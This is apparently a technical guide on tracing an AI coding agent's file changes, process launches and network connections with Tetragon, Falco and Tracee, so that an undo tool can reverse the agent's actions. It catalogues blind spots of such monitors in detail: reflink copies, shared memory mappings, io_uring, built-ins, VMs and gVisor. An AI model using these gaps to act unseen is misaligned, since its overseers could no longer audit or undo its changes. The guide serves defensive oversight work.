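process   sh            process   sh               process   sh
truncate  config.yaml   write     config.yaml      exit      sh
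write     config.yaml   exit      sh
exit      sh
```

Each column is a plausible log of some command. The middle one would be correct for a shell that appends to the file with `>>`, which preserves the old contents. An undo tool that relied on that log might cut the last 11 bytes off the file and leave the file empty. The right-hand column looks like the log of a command that changed no files, because Tetragon's default process events don't depend on the policy.

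If the command is `: > config.yaml`, which empties the file without writing to it, the middle column also loses its only file event. Nobody can find the gap by reading the log, so the developer has to check the hooks before the agent starts.

### The checks, in order

```sh
uname -r
ls -l /sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux
grep BPF_LSM /boot/config-$(uname -r)
cat /sys/kernel/security/lsm
cat /sys/kernel/security/lockdown
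sudo grep -w security_file_truncate /proc/kallsyms
sudo grep -w security_file_truncate /sys/kernel/tracing/available_filter_functions
tetra probe config
sudo tetra probe
```

`uname -r` prints the kernel release. The log's metadata includes this release so that anyone who later analyzes the log knows which functions existed in that kernel. The `ls` command confirms that the kernel includes BTF.

The next two commands check for BPF LSM, which requires a kernel compiled with `CONFIG_BPF_LSM=y` and `bpf` in the list of active security modules. If only `bpf` is missing, the user has to add it to the `lsm=` boot parameter and restart. Only policies with an `lsmhooks` section need BPF LSM. A kprobe on `security_file_permission` works without it because the kprobe attaches to an ordinary kernel function.

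Lockdown is a kernel setting that restricts even root, and `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown` shows the active mode in square brackets. Integrity mode blocks changes to the running kernel but allows tracers. Confidentiality mode also blocks reads of kernel memory, which makes Tetragon fail with "operation not permitted" and log a startup warning about lockdown.

`/proc/kallsyms` lists the kernel's symbols, while `available_filter_functions` lists the functions that the kernel's function tracer can hook. A function that appears only in `/proc/kallsyms` may not be traceable. A suffix such as `.isra.0` means the compiler produced a modified copy of the function, possibly with different arguments. The user should repeat both searches for every function in the policy. Before version 1.7.0, Tetragon could not load policies on machines that hide kernel addresses completely (`kptr_restrict` set to 2).

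`tetra probe config` reports how the distributor compiled the kernel. An `n` does not always indicate a problem. For example, the sample output in Tetragon's documentation has `n` for `CONFIG_HAVE_BPF_JIT` but `y` for `CONFIG_HAVE_EBPF_JIT`. `tetra probe` loads small test programs to find out what works. In its sample output, `lsm` and `kprobe_multi` are both false. Without `lsm`, BPF LSM policies won't work, but without `kprobe_multi`, Tetragon should only have to attach its kprobes one at a time.

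None of these commands shows that the kernel still calls the function. For that, the developer has to trigger each hook and look for its event. The following script uses a scratch directory that the policy covers:

```sh
mkdir hooktest && cd hooktest
echo one > f                                     # create and write
: > f                                            # truncate while opening
python3 -c 'import os; os.truncate("f", 0)'      # truncate by path
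chmod 600 f
mv f g
rm g
curl -s http://127.0.0.1:9/                      # attempt a connection
```

The line `: > f` is necessary because a redirection that creates a new file has nothing to truncate and never reaches the truncation hook. Each command should produce the events its hooks are meant to report, so a missing event points to a particular hook. The script should run from the agent's shell, since a policy that works for the developer's account may filter out events from the agent's. It should run again after every kernel upgrade and every change to the policy or the tracer. Falco's documentation recommends its `event-generator` program for a similar purpose. That program imitates suspicious behaviour to test detection rules, so checking that the tracer records ordinary changes to project files still requires a script like the one above.

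### Minimum kernels for the three tracers

Tetragon requires Linux 4.19 and BTF. The FAQ lists 4.19, 5.4, 5.10, 5.15 and a development kernel as tested, and the 1.7.0 release notes add 6.18. The project recommends the newest stable kernel because some features do not work on older ones.

Falco's modern eBPF probe needs BTF and the ring buffer, so it requires Linux 5.8 or later, or an older kernel with equivalent backports. Falco has removed its legacy eBPF probe, which the 0.43 documentation already marked as deprecated, so users on older kernels need the kernel module. The module is installed separately, and Falco checks at startup that the module's version is compatible.

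New kernels can also reduce what Falco records. Its developers automatically add new system calls as generic events. According to Falco's report on system-call coverage, a generic event records that the call occurred but not its arguments. If a new call changes a file, Falco's log can omit the file's name until someone writes code to extract the arguments.

Tracee has usually supported long-term kernels from 5.4 onward, as well as RHEL 8's 4.18 kernel. A recent architecture change may have altered these limits, so users on older kernels should check support with the hook test.

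### Containers, virtual machines and gVisor

An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so a tracer on the host can record what an agent does inside it. The log may use the container's paths, so an undo tool may have to translate them. For example, `/app/config.yaml` in the container might be `/home/dev/app/config.yaml` on the host.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel. If an agent inside it deletes `old.log`, the host's kernel handles only a write to the file that serves as the virtual machine's disk, and the host's log doesn't record the deletion. Some container systems, such as Kata Containers, start a small virtual machine for each container, so the developer uses the same commands as with ordinary containers, but the host's log is nearly empty. The tracer has to run inside the virtual machine, under an account that the agent cannot control.

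This applies to every Mac, because Macs run Linux containers in a virtual machine. The FAQ recommends a recent Docker Desktop, such as 24.0.6 with its 6.4.16 kernel, because the virtual machines in older versions lacked BTF.

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a kernel written as an ordinary program between the container and the host. When the agent's command makes a system call, gVisor handles it and makes only the host calls that it needs. A host tracer therefore attributes file operations to gVisor's processes and not to `mv` or `python3`, and operations that gVisor completes in its own memory never reach the host. gVisor can report its own events, and Falco has had an integration that reads them, though users should check that their version still includes it.

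If `uname -r` prints different releases inside the agent's environment and on the host, the agent is not using the host's kernel. Matching releases are weaker evidence that they share a kernel, because a virtual machine can run the same release as its host. Running the hook test inside the agent's environment while watching the host's log settles whether they do.

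## Recording file changes

After the hook test shows that the kernel calls the functions in a policy, the developer has to decide whether the policy covers enough functions. A hook on writes alone would record step (a) of `setup.sh` and the first half of step (b), but would miss the rename, the deletion in step (c) and the new permission mode in step (d). Linux has about a dozen operations that alter files or directories, and an undo record needs a hook for each.

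### A hook for each operation

The functions below run just before the kernel makes a change, so an eBPF program attached to one can still read the old state. Several receive a dentry, the kernel's record of one name in one directory, which points to that name's inode.

| Operation | Function to hook | What the arguments identify | Old state to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a file | `security_file_open` | Open file, with a flag if this open created it | None |
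| Write | `security_file_permission` | Open file and type of access | Size |
| Truncate or extend | `security_file_truncate`, `security_path_truncate` | Open file, or path | Size |
| Rename | `security_path_rename` | Old and new directory and name | Inode that moves, and any inode it replaces |
| Add a hard link | `security_path_link` | Existing file, new directory and name | Link count |
| Add a symbolic link | `security_path_symlink` | Directory, name and target text | None |
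| Delete a file | `security_path_unlink` | Directory and name | Inode, link count, mode, owner |
| Change the mode | `security_path_chmod` | Path and new mode | Old mode |
| Change the owner | `security_path_chown` | Path, new user and group | Old user and group |
| Set or remove an extended attribute | `security_inode_setxattr`, `security_inode_removexattr` | File and attribute name | Old value, which needs a separate read |
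| Set timestamps | `vfs_utimes` | Path and new times | Old times |
| Make a directory | `security_path_mkdir` | Parent, name and mode | None |
| Remove a directory | `security_path_rmdir` | Parent and name | Inode, mode, owner |

The `security_path_` functions exist only in kernels compiled with `CONFIG_SECURITY_PATH`. *FileMon*, part of the eBPF security tool Bombini, uses them for truncation, deletion, symbolic links, and changes of mode and owner. In kernels without them, a tracer can use `security_inode_rename`, `security_inode_unlink` and similar functions, which run at nearly the same point but receive the directory's inode instead of its path.

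Exein's *File System Monitor* uses the `security_inode_create` hook to detect new files, but the hook can also run for files that already exist. A shell opens the target of every `>` with a flag that creates the file if it is missing. If the file's name is not in the kernel's cache of recent lookups, the kernel calls this hook before it checks whether the file exists. The log could then contain a "create" event for an existing `config.yaml`, and an undo tool that reversed the event would delete the file. The `f_mode` field of the open file is a safer source, because the kernel sets one of its bits (0x100000 on current kernels) only when it creates the file.

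Since all these functions run before the change, a second event has to report the outcome. The outcome can come from the return value of `vfs_rename` for a rename, `vfs_unlink` for a deletion, or `notify_change` for a change to a file's mode, owner, size or timestamps. Cui and colleagues' Agent-Warden similarly updates its record only if a read or write transferred at least one byte or a rename returned 0.

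Extended attributes are named values attached to a file, such as an SELinux security label. Before Linux 6.2, setting an access control list, which gives extra users or groups access, also called `security_inode_setxattr`. Since 6.2, it has called a separate function, `security_inode_set_acl`.

### The events that steps (a) to (d) should produce

Suppose the workspace is `/home/dev/app`, and `config.yaml`, `settings.json`, `old.log` and `deploy.key` have inode numbers 101 to 104. With all the hooks in place, the file events should appear in this order:

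```text
step  process  operation  object                               inode
(a)   sh       open       config.yaml, for writing             101
      sh       truncate   config.yaml, old size 24             101
      sh       write      config.yaml                          101
(b)   sh       open       settings.json.tmp, created           105
      sh       write      settings.json.tmp                    105
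      mv       rename     settings.json.tmp -> settings.json   105, replaces 102
(c)   rm       unlink     old.log, 1 link                      103
(d)   chmod    chmod      deploy.key, 600 -> 644               104
```

In step (b), the rename removes the old `settings.json` without an unlink event. The log shows the loss only if the rename event includes the inode of the file being replaced. According to Aqua Security's *security_inode_rename*, Tracee's rename event contains the old and new paths but no inode numbers, so it looks the same whether or not the rename destroyed a file. Tracee's deletion event does include the inode number, the device number and the time of the last change, according to Aqua Security's *security_inode_unlink*.

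A tracer on system calls may also record two renames in step (b), because GNU `mv` usually first tries a rename that fails with `EEXIST` if the target exists, then retries without that restriction. `security_path_rename` runs only for the attempt that gets past the check for an existing file.

A tracer can print the modes in step (d) as decimal numbers. Octal 644 is 420 in decimal. The old mode, read directly from the inode, is 33152, or octal 100600, meaning a regular file with mode 600.

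### A Tetragon policy for writes in a workspace

This policy adapts Tetragon's sample file policy, which watches `/etc/`. It covers changes to file contents under `/home/dev/app`.

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v1alpha1
kind: TracingPolicy
metadata:
  name: "workspace-writes"
spec:
  kprobes:
  - call: "security_file_permission"
    syscall: false
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "file"
    - index: 1
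      type: "int"
      label: "access"
    - index: 0
      type: "uint64"
      resolve: "f_inode.i_ino"
      label: "inode"
    - index: 0
      type: "uint32"
      resolve: "f_inode.i_sb.s_dev"
      label: "device"
    - index: 0
      type: "uint32"
      resolve: "f_inode.i_generation"
      label: "generation"
    selectors:
    - matchArgs:
      - args: [0]
        operator: "Prefix"
        values: ["/home/dev/app/"]
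      - args: [1]
        operator: "Equal"
        values: ["2"]
  - call: "security_mmap_file"
    syscall: false
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "file"
    - index: 1
      type: "uint32"
      label: "protection"
    - index: 2
      type: "uint32"
      label: "flags"
    selectors:
    - matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Prefix"
        values: ["/home/dev/app/"]
      - index: 2
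        operator: "Mask"
        values: ["1"]
  - call: "security_file_truncate"
    syscall: false
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "file"
    selectors:
    - matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Prefix"
        values: ["/home/dev/app/"]
  - call: "security_path_truncate"
    syscall: false
    ignore:
      callNotFound: true
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "path"
    selectors:
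    - matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Prefix"
        values: ["/home/dev/app/"]
```

The first four lines identify the file as a Tetragon policy and give it a name, which Tetragon copies into every event the policy produces. Each entry under `kprobes` attaches to one kernel function, and `syscall: false` means that the function is not a system call.

The `args` list for `security_file_permission` selects which of the kernel function's arguments go into the event. `index` is an argument's position, counting from zero. With type `file`, Tetragon converts the kernel's file object into a full path and reports the file's permissions, for example `-rw-r--r--`. The integer at index 1 is the access mask, in which 2 means a write.

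The next three entries use the file object at index 0 again. Each `resolve` line follows pointers from that object to a single field, which needs Linux 5.4 or later. These five entries are the most that Tetragon accepts per hook. You can write to a test file to confirm that all five values appear.

The kernel part sends an event only if every filter in the same `matchArgs` block under `selectors` matches. Here the path must start with the workspace directory and the access must be a write. `args: [0]` means the first entry in the policy's own list, which avoids ambiguity because four entries share index 0. The trailing slash in the prefix excludes neighbouring directories such as `/home/dev/app-old`.

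`security_mmap_file` runs when a program maps a file into its memory. The filter on the flags keeps only shared mappings, because changes in a private mapping never reach the file. The policy records the protection flags without filtering on them, so the log will also include some read-only mappings.

The policy has two truncation hooks because newer kernels split the old function. It omits the sample's `return: true`, which would add a second kernel message for every write without showing whether the write succeeded.

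Renames, deletions and the other operations need further entries. Their directory argument has type `path`, and its value for a file directly inside the workspace is `/home/dev/app`, without a final slash. The prefix for those hooks therefore has to omit the slash, or the events for `old.log` and `settings.json` won't match. A rename hook also needs two selectors, one for the old directory and one for the new, to capture moves into and out of the workspace. Tetragon sends the event if either selector matches.

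### The nearest Falco rule and Tracee policy

Falco's closest equivalent is a rule that matches files opened for writing:

```yaml
- rule: Workspace file opened for writing
  desc: A process opened a workspace file with write access
  condition: >
    evt.type in (open, openat, openat2, creat)
    and evt.is_open_write = true and fd.num >= 0
    and fd.name startswith /home/dev/app/
  output: >
    opened file=%fd.name device=%fd.dev inode=%fd.ino
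    pid=%proc.pid command=%proc.cmdline
  priority: NOTICE
```

The condition `fd.num >= 0` excludes failed opens. Renames, deletions and mode changes need a second rule on system calls such as `renameat2`, `unlinkat` and `fchmodat`, and that rule can print a named argument of each call. Falco's *Supported Fields for Conditions and Outputs* gives the example `evt.arg.target`, the target of a new symbolic link.

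In Tracee, one policy can combine several events:

```yaml
apiVersion: tracee.aquasec.com/v1beta1
kind: Policy
metadata:
  name: workspace-changes
  annotations:
    description: File changes in the workspace
spec:
  scope:
    - global
  rules:
    - event: file_modification
      filters:
        - data.file_path=/home/dev/app/*
    - event: security_inode_rename
    - event: security_inode_unlink
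      filters:
        - data.pathname=*/dev/app/*
```

Older releases may require `args.` instead of `data.`. The rename rule has no filter because either the old or the new path may be in the workspace. The deletion filter starts with a wildcard because `security_inode_unlink` receives no information about mounts. If `/home` is a separate filesystem, Tracee probably reports the deleted file's path as `/dev/app/old.log`, without `/home`.

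Aqua Security says the unlink event also covers directories. But the kernel calls a different function, `security_inode_rmdir`, when a program removes a directory, so a user should test the event with `rmdir` before relying on that description.

### Recording every write or every open

A program copying a 1 GiB file in 128 KiB blocks makes 8,192 writes but opens and closes the file only once. Hooking every write therefore produces far more events than hooking opens or closes, and adds little if the undo tool restores files from complete copies.

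Events for individual writes are useful when someone needs to know which bytes changed, or in what order two processes wrote to the same file. Tracee's event for ordinary writes includes the starting position and the number of bytes requested (Aqua Security, *vfs_write*), so the write in step (a) would appear as 11 bytes at position 0. Tracee's event for calls that write several buffers at once includes the number of buffers but not the number of bytes (Aqua Security, *vfs_writev*).

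According to Aqua Security's *file_modification*, Tracee sends the `file_modification` event once between the open and the close of a file, with the file's ctime (the time of its last change) before and after the change. Tracee may report the same change twice if its table of open files overflows, but the duplicate doesn't harm an undo record.

The two times can be equal even though the file changed, because the kernel's ordinary clock for file timestamps advances only every few milliseconds, and the shell's truncation and write in step (a) are microseconds apart. Newer kernels can use a finer clock, but only when a program has recently read the file's timestamps, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Multigrain Timestamps*.

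Whatever the event volume, logging opens has the advantage that a program normally has to open a file for writing before it can change the contents by any method (truncation by path is an exception). To log opens, the Tetragon policy has to hook `security_file_open` instead of `security_file_permission`, and its `access` entry has to read `f_mode` through `resolve`, with a `Mask` filter for the value 2, which marks a file open for writing. The log will include files that a program opened for writing but never changed, which the undo tool can rule out by comparing contents.

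Isovalent points out that a hook on file opens misses any file that was already open when the tracer attached. The tracer therefore has to start before the agent and any long-running helper the agent uses, such as a language server.

The kernel function `__fput` marks the end of writing better than a close does, because it runs once no references to the open file remain, including copied descriptors and memory mappings. In step (a), the shell copies descriptor 3 to descriptor 1, closes descriptor 3, and then writes, so a recorder that stopped watching at the first close would miss the write.

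### From a descriptor to a path

A write call identifies the file as descriptor 1. To get a path, the tracer follows the kernel's own links:

```text
descriptor 1  ->  file object  ->  dentry "config.yaml" + mount
dentries:  config.yaml -> app -> dev -> root of the /home filesystem
mount:     attached at "home" in the root filesystem
result:    /home/dev/app/config.yaml
```

Each dentry holds one name and a link to its parent. Following these links leads only to the root of the filesystem, and the mount is needed to find where that filesystem sits in the whole tree. This is why an argument of type `dentry` yields a path within one mount only, a limit stated in Tetragon's documentation. If `/home` is a separate filesystem, a `dentry` argument gives `/home/dev/app/config.yaml` as `/dev/app/config.yaml`, and a filter for `/home/dev/app/` silently discards every event. The types `file` and `path`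 include the mount. On kernels before 5.3 they are limited to 256 path components, which rarely matters because few directory trees are that deep.

Tetragon can also keep its own table of descriptors and file names. A policy adds an entry with the action `FollowFD` when a program opens a file, copies it with `CopyFD` when the program duplicates the descriptor, and deletes it with `UnfollowFD` on close. According to the documentation, the policy's writer is responsible for keeping the table correct. A hook that receives the file object is more reliable for an undo record, because the kernel keeps track of which file each descriptor refers to.

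Relative paths cause a different problem. In step (c), `rm` passes the kernel only `old.log`, and the `cwd` field in Tetragon's process data gives the working directory at launch. If a script runs `cd build` and then `echo x > out.txt`, the shell changes directory without a new process event, so `cwd` is out of date. Some calls also resolve relative paths from an open directory instead of the working directory. The dentry avoids both problems because it is already linked to the correct parent directory.

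A file with **hard links** has several paths, and an event contains only the one the program used. The JavaScript package manager pnpm often hard-links packages from a store that all of a user's projects share. If an agent edits such a file in place under `node_modules`, the copy in the store and in every other linked project changes too, but the log shows only one path in one project. If the tracer also records the link count (`f_inode.i_nlink`), a value above 1 means the file has other names, which `find -inum` can locate.

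**Mounts and containers.** If the agent's container mounts the workspace at `/app`, the policy will match nothing there until someone adds `/app/` to its prefixes. That prefix would match `/app/` in every other container on the machine, so the record also needs the mount namespace or container name.

An undo tool can translate paths back using `/proc/<pid>/mountinfo`, which lists each mount's source directory and mount point. It has to save this file while the container is running.

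Many container systems keep the image read-only and copy a file from it to a writable layer on the first write. The kernel runs `security_inode_copy_up` just before that copy, so a hook there can record that the container is about to get its own version of the file.

Renaming a directory with a command such as `mv src lib` produces one event but changes the path of every file under that directory. An undo tool that looks up an earlier event for `src/main.py` has to apply the later rename to find the file.

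Isovalent's commercial edition of Tetragon avoids much of this by matching inodes. A scanner finds the inodes of the files a user lists and stores them in an eBPF map, which programs in the kernel update as files are added or removed. Tetragon's events contain the inode number, the filesystem, the parent directory's inode and the mount namespace. The in-kernel update can't handle some renames, in which case Tetragon either blocks the rename or rescans the filesystem.

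### Why the path needs an inode, device and generation

An inode number identifies a file only within one filesystem, and only while the file exists. If an agent creates `build.tmp` with inode 105, deletes it, and then creates `report.md`, the filesystem may give the new file inode 105 too. A log without generation numbers would then appear to show one file with two names, and an undo tool could apply the earlier writes to the wrong file. Filesystems such as ext4 store a generation number that normally changes when an inode number is reused, so device, inode and generation together distinguish the two files. `lsattr -v` prints the generation of an existing file.

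The kernel stores device 8:1 as 8388609, while `stat -c %d` prints it as 2049, so the undo tool has to convert one form to the other. On Btrfs, inode numbers are unique only within a subvolume, and the policy above records the same device number for all subvolumes of a filesystem. Fedora puts the system and the home directories in separate subvolumes by default, so the path is still necessary there to tell two files apart.

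Labels in the kernel cannot replace these numbers. Agent-Warden attaches its labels to the in-memory copy of each inode, and Cui and colleagues note that a label disappears if the kernel reclaims that copy under memory pressure or the machine restarts.

### Routes that a write hook can miss

Many common programs change files without calling `write`. The table shows which events each configuration should produce.

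| Route | Ordinary use | Tetragon policy above | Tracee's `vfs_write` and `vfs_writev` | Falco rule above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `write`, `writev` | Most programs | Each call | Each call | The open |
| `copy_file_range`, `sendfile` | `cp` | Each call | None | The open |
| `splice` | Copying from a pipe to a file | Each call | None | The open |
| Reflink | `cp` on Btrfs or XFS | The clone | None | The open |
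| Shared memory mapping | Linkers such as lld and mold | The mapping | None | The open |
| io_uring | Databases and storage software | Each write | None | The open, if a system call made it |
| Write by the kernel | Core dump after a crash | None | None | None |

In practice, a `vfs_write` hook is most likely to miss a plain `cp`. Since version 9.0, GNU `cp` has first tried a reflink, in which the new file shares the old one's disk blocks until either changes, and then `copy_file_range`, in which the kernel copies the data itself. Neither goes through `vfs_write`, so an agent that runs `cp template.yaml config.yaml` can replace all of `config.yaml` without triggering an event there. Both make the permission check that Tetragon's file policy hooks, as does `fallocate`, which can blank out part of a file.

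The `file_modification` event attaches at a lower level, where the kernel updates a file's timestamps, so it catches more ways of changing a file than Tracee's write events do. However, Btrfs, and XFS on recent kernels, appear to update timestamps for ordinary writes through other functions, so the event may miss those writes. A user should test it on the filesystem that holds the workspace.

No security hook runs when a program stores a byte in a shared mapping, so the undo tool has to treat the file as possibly changed from when it is mapped until `__fput` runs. A linker that writes its output through a mapping can leave a new program on disk without triggering any write events.

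A program using io_uring places requests in a queue it shares with the kernel. A tracer on system calls can record that the program uses the queue, but not the requests inside it, which may include opens, renames and deletions as well as writes. The functions in the operations table still run. Before Linux 5.12, a kernel worker might carry out a request, so an event recorded there could name that worker instead of the program. Since 5.12, the workers have been threads of the program's own process. Agent-Warden covers neither io_uring nor memory mappings, and Cui and colleagues list both as future work.

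Tracee has another event, described in Aqua Security's *\_\_kernel_write*, for writes that the kernel makes itself. The kernel write most likely to put a file in a workspace is a core dump, the memory image that a crashed program can leave behind. A hook on `security_file_open` should also record it.

Three commands extend the earlier hook test to these routes. The last needs `fio`, a disk benchmark.

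```sh
echo one > f
cp f g
python3 -c 'import mmap
with open("f", "r+b") as h:
    m = mmap.mmap(h.fileno(), 0); m[0:1] = b"X"; m.close()'
fio --name=t --filename=h --size=4k --rw=write --ioengine=io_uring
```

Under the Tetragon policy, `cp` and `fio` should produce write events, and Python should produce a mapping event for `f` and no write.

The filesystem offers a check that doesn't depend on any hook. A program can set a file's modification time to any value, as `cp -p` and `tar` do, but it cannot set the ctime, and the kernel updates the ctime whenever the contents or metadata change. After a command finishes, the developer can list everything that changed since it started:

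```sh
find /home/dev/app -newerct "2026-10-07 10:00:00"
```

Each file in the output should have at least one event in the log. A deleted file can't appear in the output, but its directory will, since removing a name changes the directory. If a directory appears and the log has no creation, rename or deletion inside it and no change to its own metadata, the log is missing at least one event.

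## Recording process launches and network connections

To record the web server in step (e) of `setup.sh` and the upload in step (f), a tracer has to hook process launches and network calls. Neither the server nor the upload changes a file in the workspace, so hooks on file changes miss both.

### Fork, exec and exit

Linux starts a program in two steps. A process calls fork (or the more general clone), and the kernel copies the process and gives the copy a new process number, or PID. The copy then calls exec, which replaces the program in its memory and keeps the PID. When the program finishes, the process exits with a status number, by convention 0 for success.

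By default, Tetragon reports each exec and exit, but not a fork on its own. A shell forks without calling exec when it runs commands in parentheses in the background. If a script contains `(echo x > late.txt) &`, the process that writes to `late.txt` has no launch event. Tetragon's documentation includes an example event from a bash process forked this way. Tetragon gives the forked process its own identifier and lists its program as `/bin/bash` and its parent as the original bash. An undo tool that finds an identifier with no launch event should therefore look up the parent.

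### A process_exec event, field by field

For step (f), Tetragon should produce an event like this one, shortened here and with invented values:

```json
{"process_exec": {
  "process": {
    "exec_id": "ZGV2Ym94OjgxMjM0NTY3ODkwMTI6NDMxOA==",
    "pid": 4318,
    "uid": 1000,
    "cwd": "/home/dev/app",
    "binary": "/usr/bin/curl",
    "arguments": "-s -o /dev/null -d @config.yaml https://register.example/v1/projects",
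    "flags": "execve clone",
    "start_time": "2026-10-07T10:00:02.456789012Z",
    "auid": 1000,
    "parent_exec_id": "ZGV2Ym94OjgxMjM0MDEyMzQ1Njc6NDMxMg=="
  },
  "parent": {"pid": 4312, "binary": "/usr/bin/sh", "arguments": "setup.sh"}
}}
```

The shell replaces `$REGISTER_URL` with its value before it launches `curl`, so the event's `arguments` field contains the real address, which is missing from the transcript.

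According to Tetragon's *Reference*, `uid` is the effective user, which the kernel uses for permission checks. `auid` is the account that logged in, and it stays the same when a process switches user. If an agent logged in as user 1000 runs a command through `sudo`, the event has `uid` 0 and `auid` 1000. An `auid` of 4294967295 means the kernel has no login on record, which is common in containers.

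`cwd` is the working directory at launch, and `start_time` is the launch time. `flags` contains notes about how Tetragon obtained the event. For example, `procFS` means that the process was already running when Tetragon started, and Tetragon read its details from `/proc`.

`exec_id` identifies one launch, and `parent_exec_id` identifies the launch that led to it. The value above is base64 for `devbox:8123456789012:4318`, which contains the machine's name, a clock reading in nanoseconds and the PID. The identifiers in Tetragon's published examples decode to the same format. The *Reference* specifies only that the identifier is unique over time and across a cluster, so a tool should compare whole identifiers and not depend on their parts.

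A PID alone doesn't reliably identify a process in the log because the kernel reuses PIDs. It assigns them in sequence and starts again from low numbers after reaching a limit, which is 32,768 on some machines and about four million on many others. A long build or test run can launch thousands of processes. If the log keeps only PIDs, an undo tool may treat the changes of two unrelated processes as the work of one, or stop the wrong process when shutting down the server from step (e). For the same reason, Tetragon's documentation recommends its filter for a PID and its descendants only for testing.

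One PID can also belong to several programs in turn. Tetragon's documentation gives the example of `bash -c "curl https://ebpf.io/applications/#tetragon"`. Bash has nothing left to do after `curl`, so it calls exec without forking first. The log records the launches of bash and `curl` about 3.4 milliseconds apart, both with PID 52699 but with different `exec_id` values. The `curl` event lacks the `clone` flag. Coding agents often run each command through `bash -c`, so their logs are likely to contain this pattern often.

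The exit event repeats the `exec_id` and adds the time and either a status code or the signal that ended the process.

### The same information in Falco and Tracee

Falco and Tracee record most of the same facts under different names. Tracee's launch event is `sched_process_exec`. Field names can change between releases, so users should confirm them by running a test command.

| Information | Tetragon | Falco | Tracee |
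|---|---|---|---|
| Process identity | `exec_id` | `proc.pid` with `proc.pid.ts` | `processEntityId` |
| Parent | `parent_exec_id` | `proc.ppid` with `proc.ppid.ts` | `parentEntityId` |
| Program | `binary` | `proc.exepath` | `pathname` |
| Arguments | `arguments` | `proc.cmdline` | `argv` |
| Working directory | `cwd` | `proc.cwd` | Not in the launch event |
| User | `uid`, `auid` | `user.uid`, `user.loginuid` | `userId` |
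| Environment | `environment_variables`, off by default | `proc.env` | `env`, off by default |
| Source of standard input | None | `proc.stdin.type` | `stdin_type`, `stdin_path` |

Falco's time fields hold the process's start time, and Tracee computes its identifier from the PID and start time, so both can distinguish processes that reuse a PID. But a process keeps its start time when it calls exec, so in the `bash -c` example both tracers should give bash and `curl` the same identity. An undo tool has to separate them by the order of their launch events.

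### What the command line leaves out

Linux accepts about 2 MB of command-line arguments by default, more than a tracer is likely to copy. An agent can easily produce long arguments, for instance by passing a whole program to `python3 -c`. Tetragon adds the flag `truncArgs` when it cuts the arguments and `errorArgs` when it fails to read them. The flag `miss` means that Tetragon couldn't find the parent's details, and the arguments are then absent. Tetragon's documentation describes all the flags as debugging aids, not reliable information, so measuring the limit is safer. A developer can run `/bin/true $(seq 1 5000)`, which passes about 24,000 bytes, and check whether the logged arguments end in 5000.

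**Scripts with a shebang line.** If the agent runs `./setup.sh` instead of `sh setup.sh`, the kernel reads the script's first line, `#!/bin/sh`, and launches `/bin/sh` with the script as an argument. Tracers differ in which of the two paths they report as the program. Tetragon's sample policy `process-exec-elf-begin`, which hooks a function that runs during the launch, reports the interpreter, not the script. The policy also resolves links, so in a container built on BusyBox, where one program provides many commands, it reports `/bin/busybox` when someone runs `id`.

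Either path shows where the script was but not what it contained, and the agent may have edited or deleted it since. On kernels with BPF LSM, Tetragon can add a hash of the executed file, computed by the kernel's integrity subsystem (IMA). Under the IMA policy in Tetragon's documentation, IMA hashes every program launched, but it hashes files opened for reading only when root opens them. When an ordinary user runs `sh setup.sh`, the shell opens the script for reading, so IMA doesn't hash it under that policy.

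**Shell built-ins.** A shell runs `echo`, `cd` and usually `kill` without launching another program, so a script containing `kill 812` usually produces no launch event for `kill`. The log then contains only the exit of process 812, which may include the signal but not the sender. A hook on `security_task_kill` can record the sender. Bash can also open a network connection without launching a program, through redirections to the special path `/dev/tcp/`.

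A launch event doesn't include a program that the process reads from standard input. In `curl -s https://example.com/install.sh | sh`, the launch event for the second process contains `sh` and no arguments. When a script feeds a program to `python3 -`, the event omits that program too. Falco and Tracee can at least report that standard input was a pipe.

A Tetragon policy can capture the text from `read` calls on descriptor 0. The policy has to set `returnCopy`, because the buffer is empty until the call returns. Tetragon can't combine that option with its larger size limit, so it keeps at most 4,096 bytes per call. Bash reads a piped script one byte at a time, which would produce an event for every character. Hooking the writes into the pipe works better, since `curl` writes in large blocks. Without either hook, the file and network hooks still record what the program does, and the missing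 text would mainly help explain why it did so.

**Environment variables.** A command such as `python3 deploy.py` may read the address of the database it changes from `DATABASE_URL`, in which case its arguments would not show which database it changed. Tetragon 1.7.0 can include the environment in launch events if the user sets `--enable-process-environment-variables`. The option is off by default because it makes events much larger and can put passwords in the log. `--filter-environment-variables` limits the record to chosen names, and redaction filters replace matching text with asterisks in both environment variables and arguments. A filter that hides a token inside a URL may also hide the part of the address a person needs to find the changed record, so it is worth testing the filter on typical commands. The event contains the environment at launch, so it misses variables the program sets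 later.

### What a connection event contains

A program that opens a TCP connection, the ordinary kind for web traffic, creates a socket, which is the kernel's object for one end of a connection. It then calls `connect` with the remote address. A tracer can attach at several points:

| Hook | When it runs | What the event adds |
|---|---|---|
| `connect` system call | Entry and exit | Descriptor, result, and the remote address as the program passed it |
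| `security_socket_connect` | Before the connection starts | The kernel's copy of the remote address and port |
| `tcp_connect` | Just before the first packet leaves | Local and remote addresses and ports |
| `tcp_sendmsg` | Each time the program sends data | Number of bytes |
| `tcp_close` | When the program closes the connection | End of the exchange |

`security_socket_connect` is also available as the LSM hook `socket_connect`. Tracing it avoids the time-of-check problem of tracing the `connect` system call. The system call's return value may not show whether the connection opened. For example, `curl` uses non-blocking sockets, so its `connect` normally returns -115 ("operation now in progress") whether or not the server ever answers. A later `tcp_sendmsg` event is better evidence that the connection opened.

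Tetragon's sample policy records when a process opens a network connection, sends data over it and closes it. With the policy loaded, running `curl http://cilium.io` logs a connection from 10.244.0.6:34965 to 104.198.14.52:80, a 73-byte send and a close. Each event also includes the process, so an undo tool can use `exec_id` to match the connection to the command line.

The connection event lacks the host name, because the program looks it up before connecting and the kernel handles only the numeric address. That address may not identify the site, since many sites can share one address at a hosting company. If the agent's environment sends web traffic through a proxy, those connections all go to the proxy's address, and the log doesn't distinguish their destinations. The launch event often includes the host name, but only if it was in the program's arguments.

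The **URL and the request body** are missing too. The 73 bytes in the example match the length of a plain page request with `curl`'s default headers, but the byte count alone doesn't show whether a request downloads something or deletes it. A policy could copy the data sent over an unencrypted connection, but with HTTPS the program encrypts the data with TLS before the kernel receives it. Uprobes on the encryption library can read the text before it is encrypted. The same method works for the agent's own traffic with its model.

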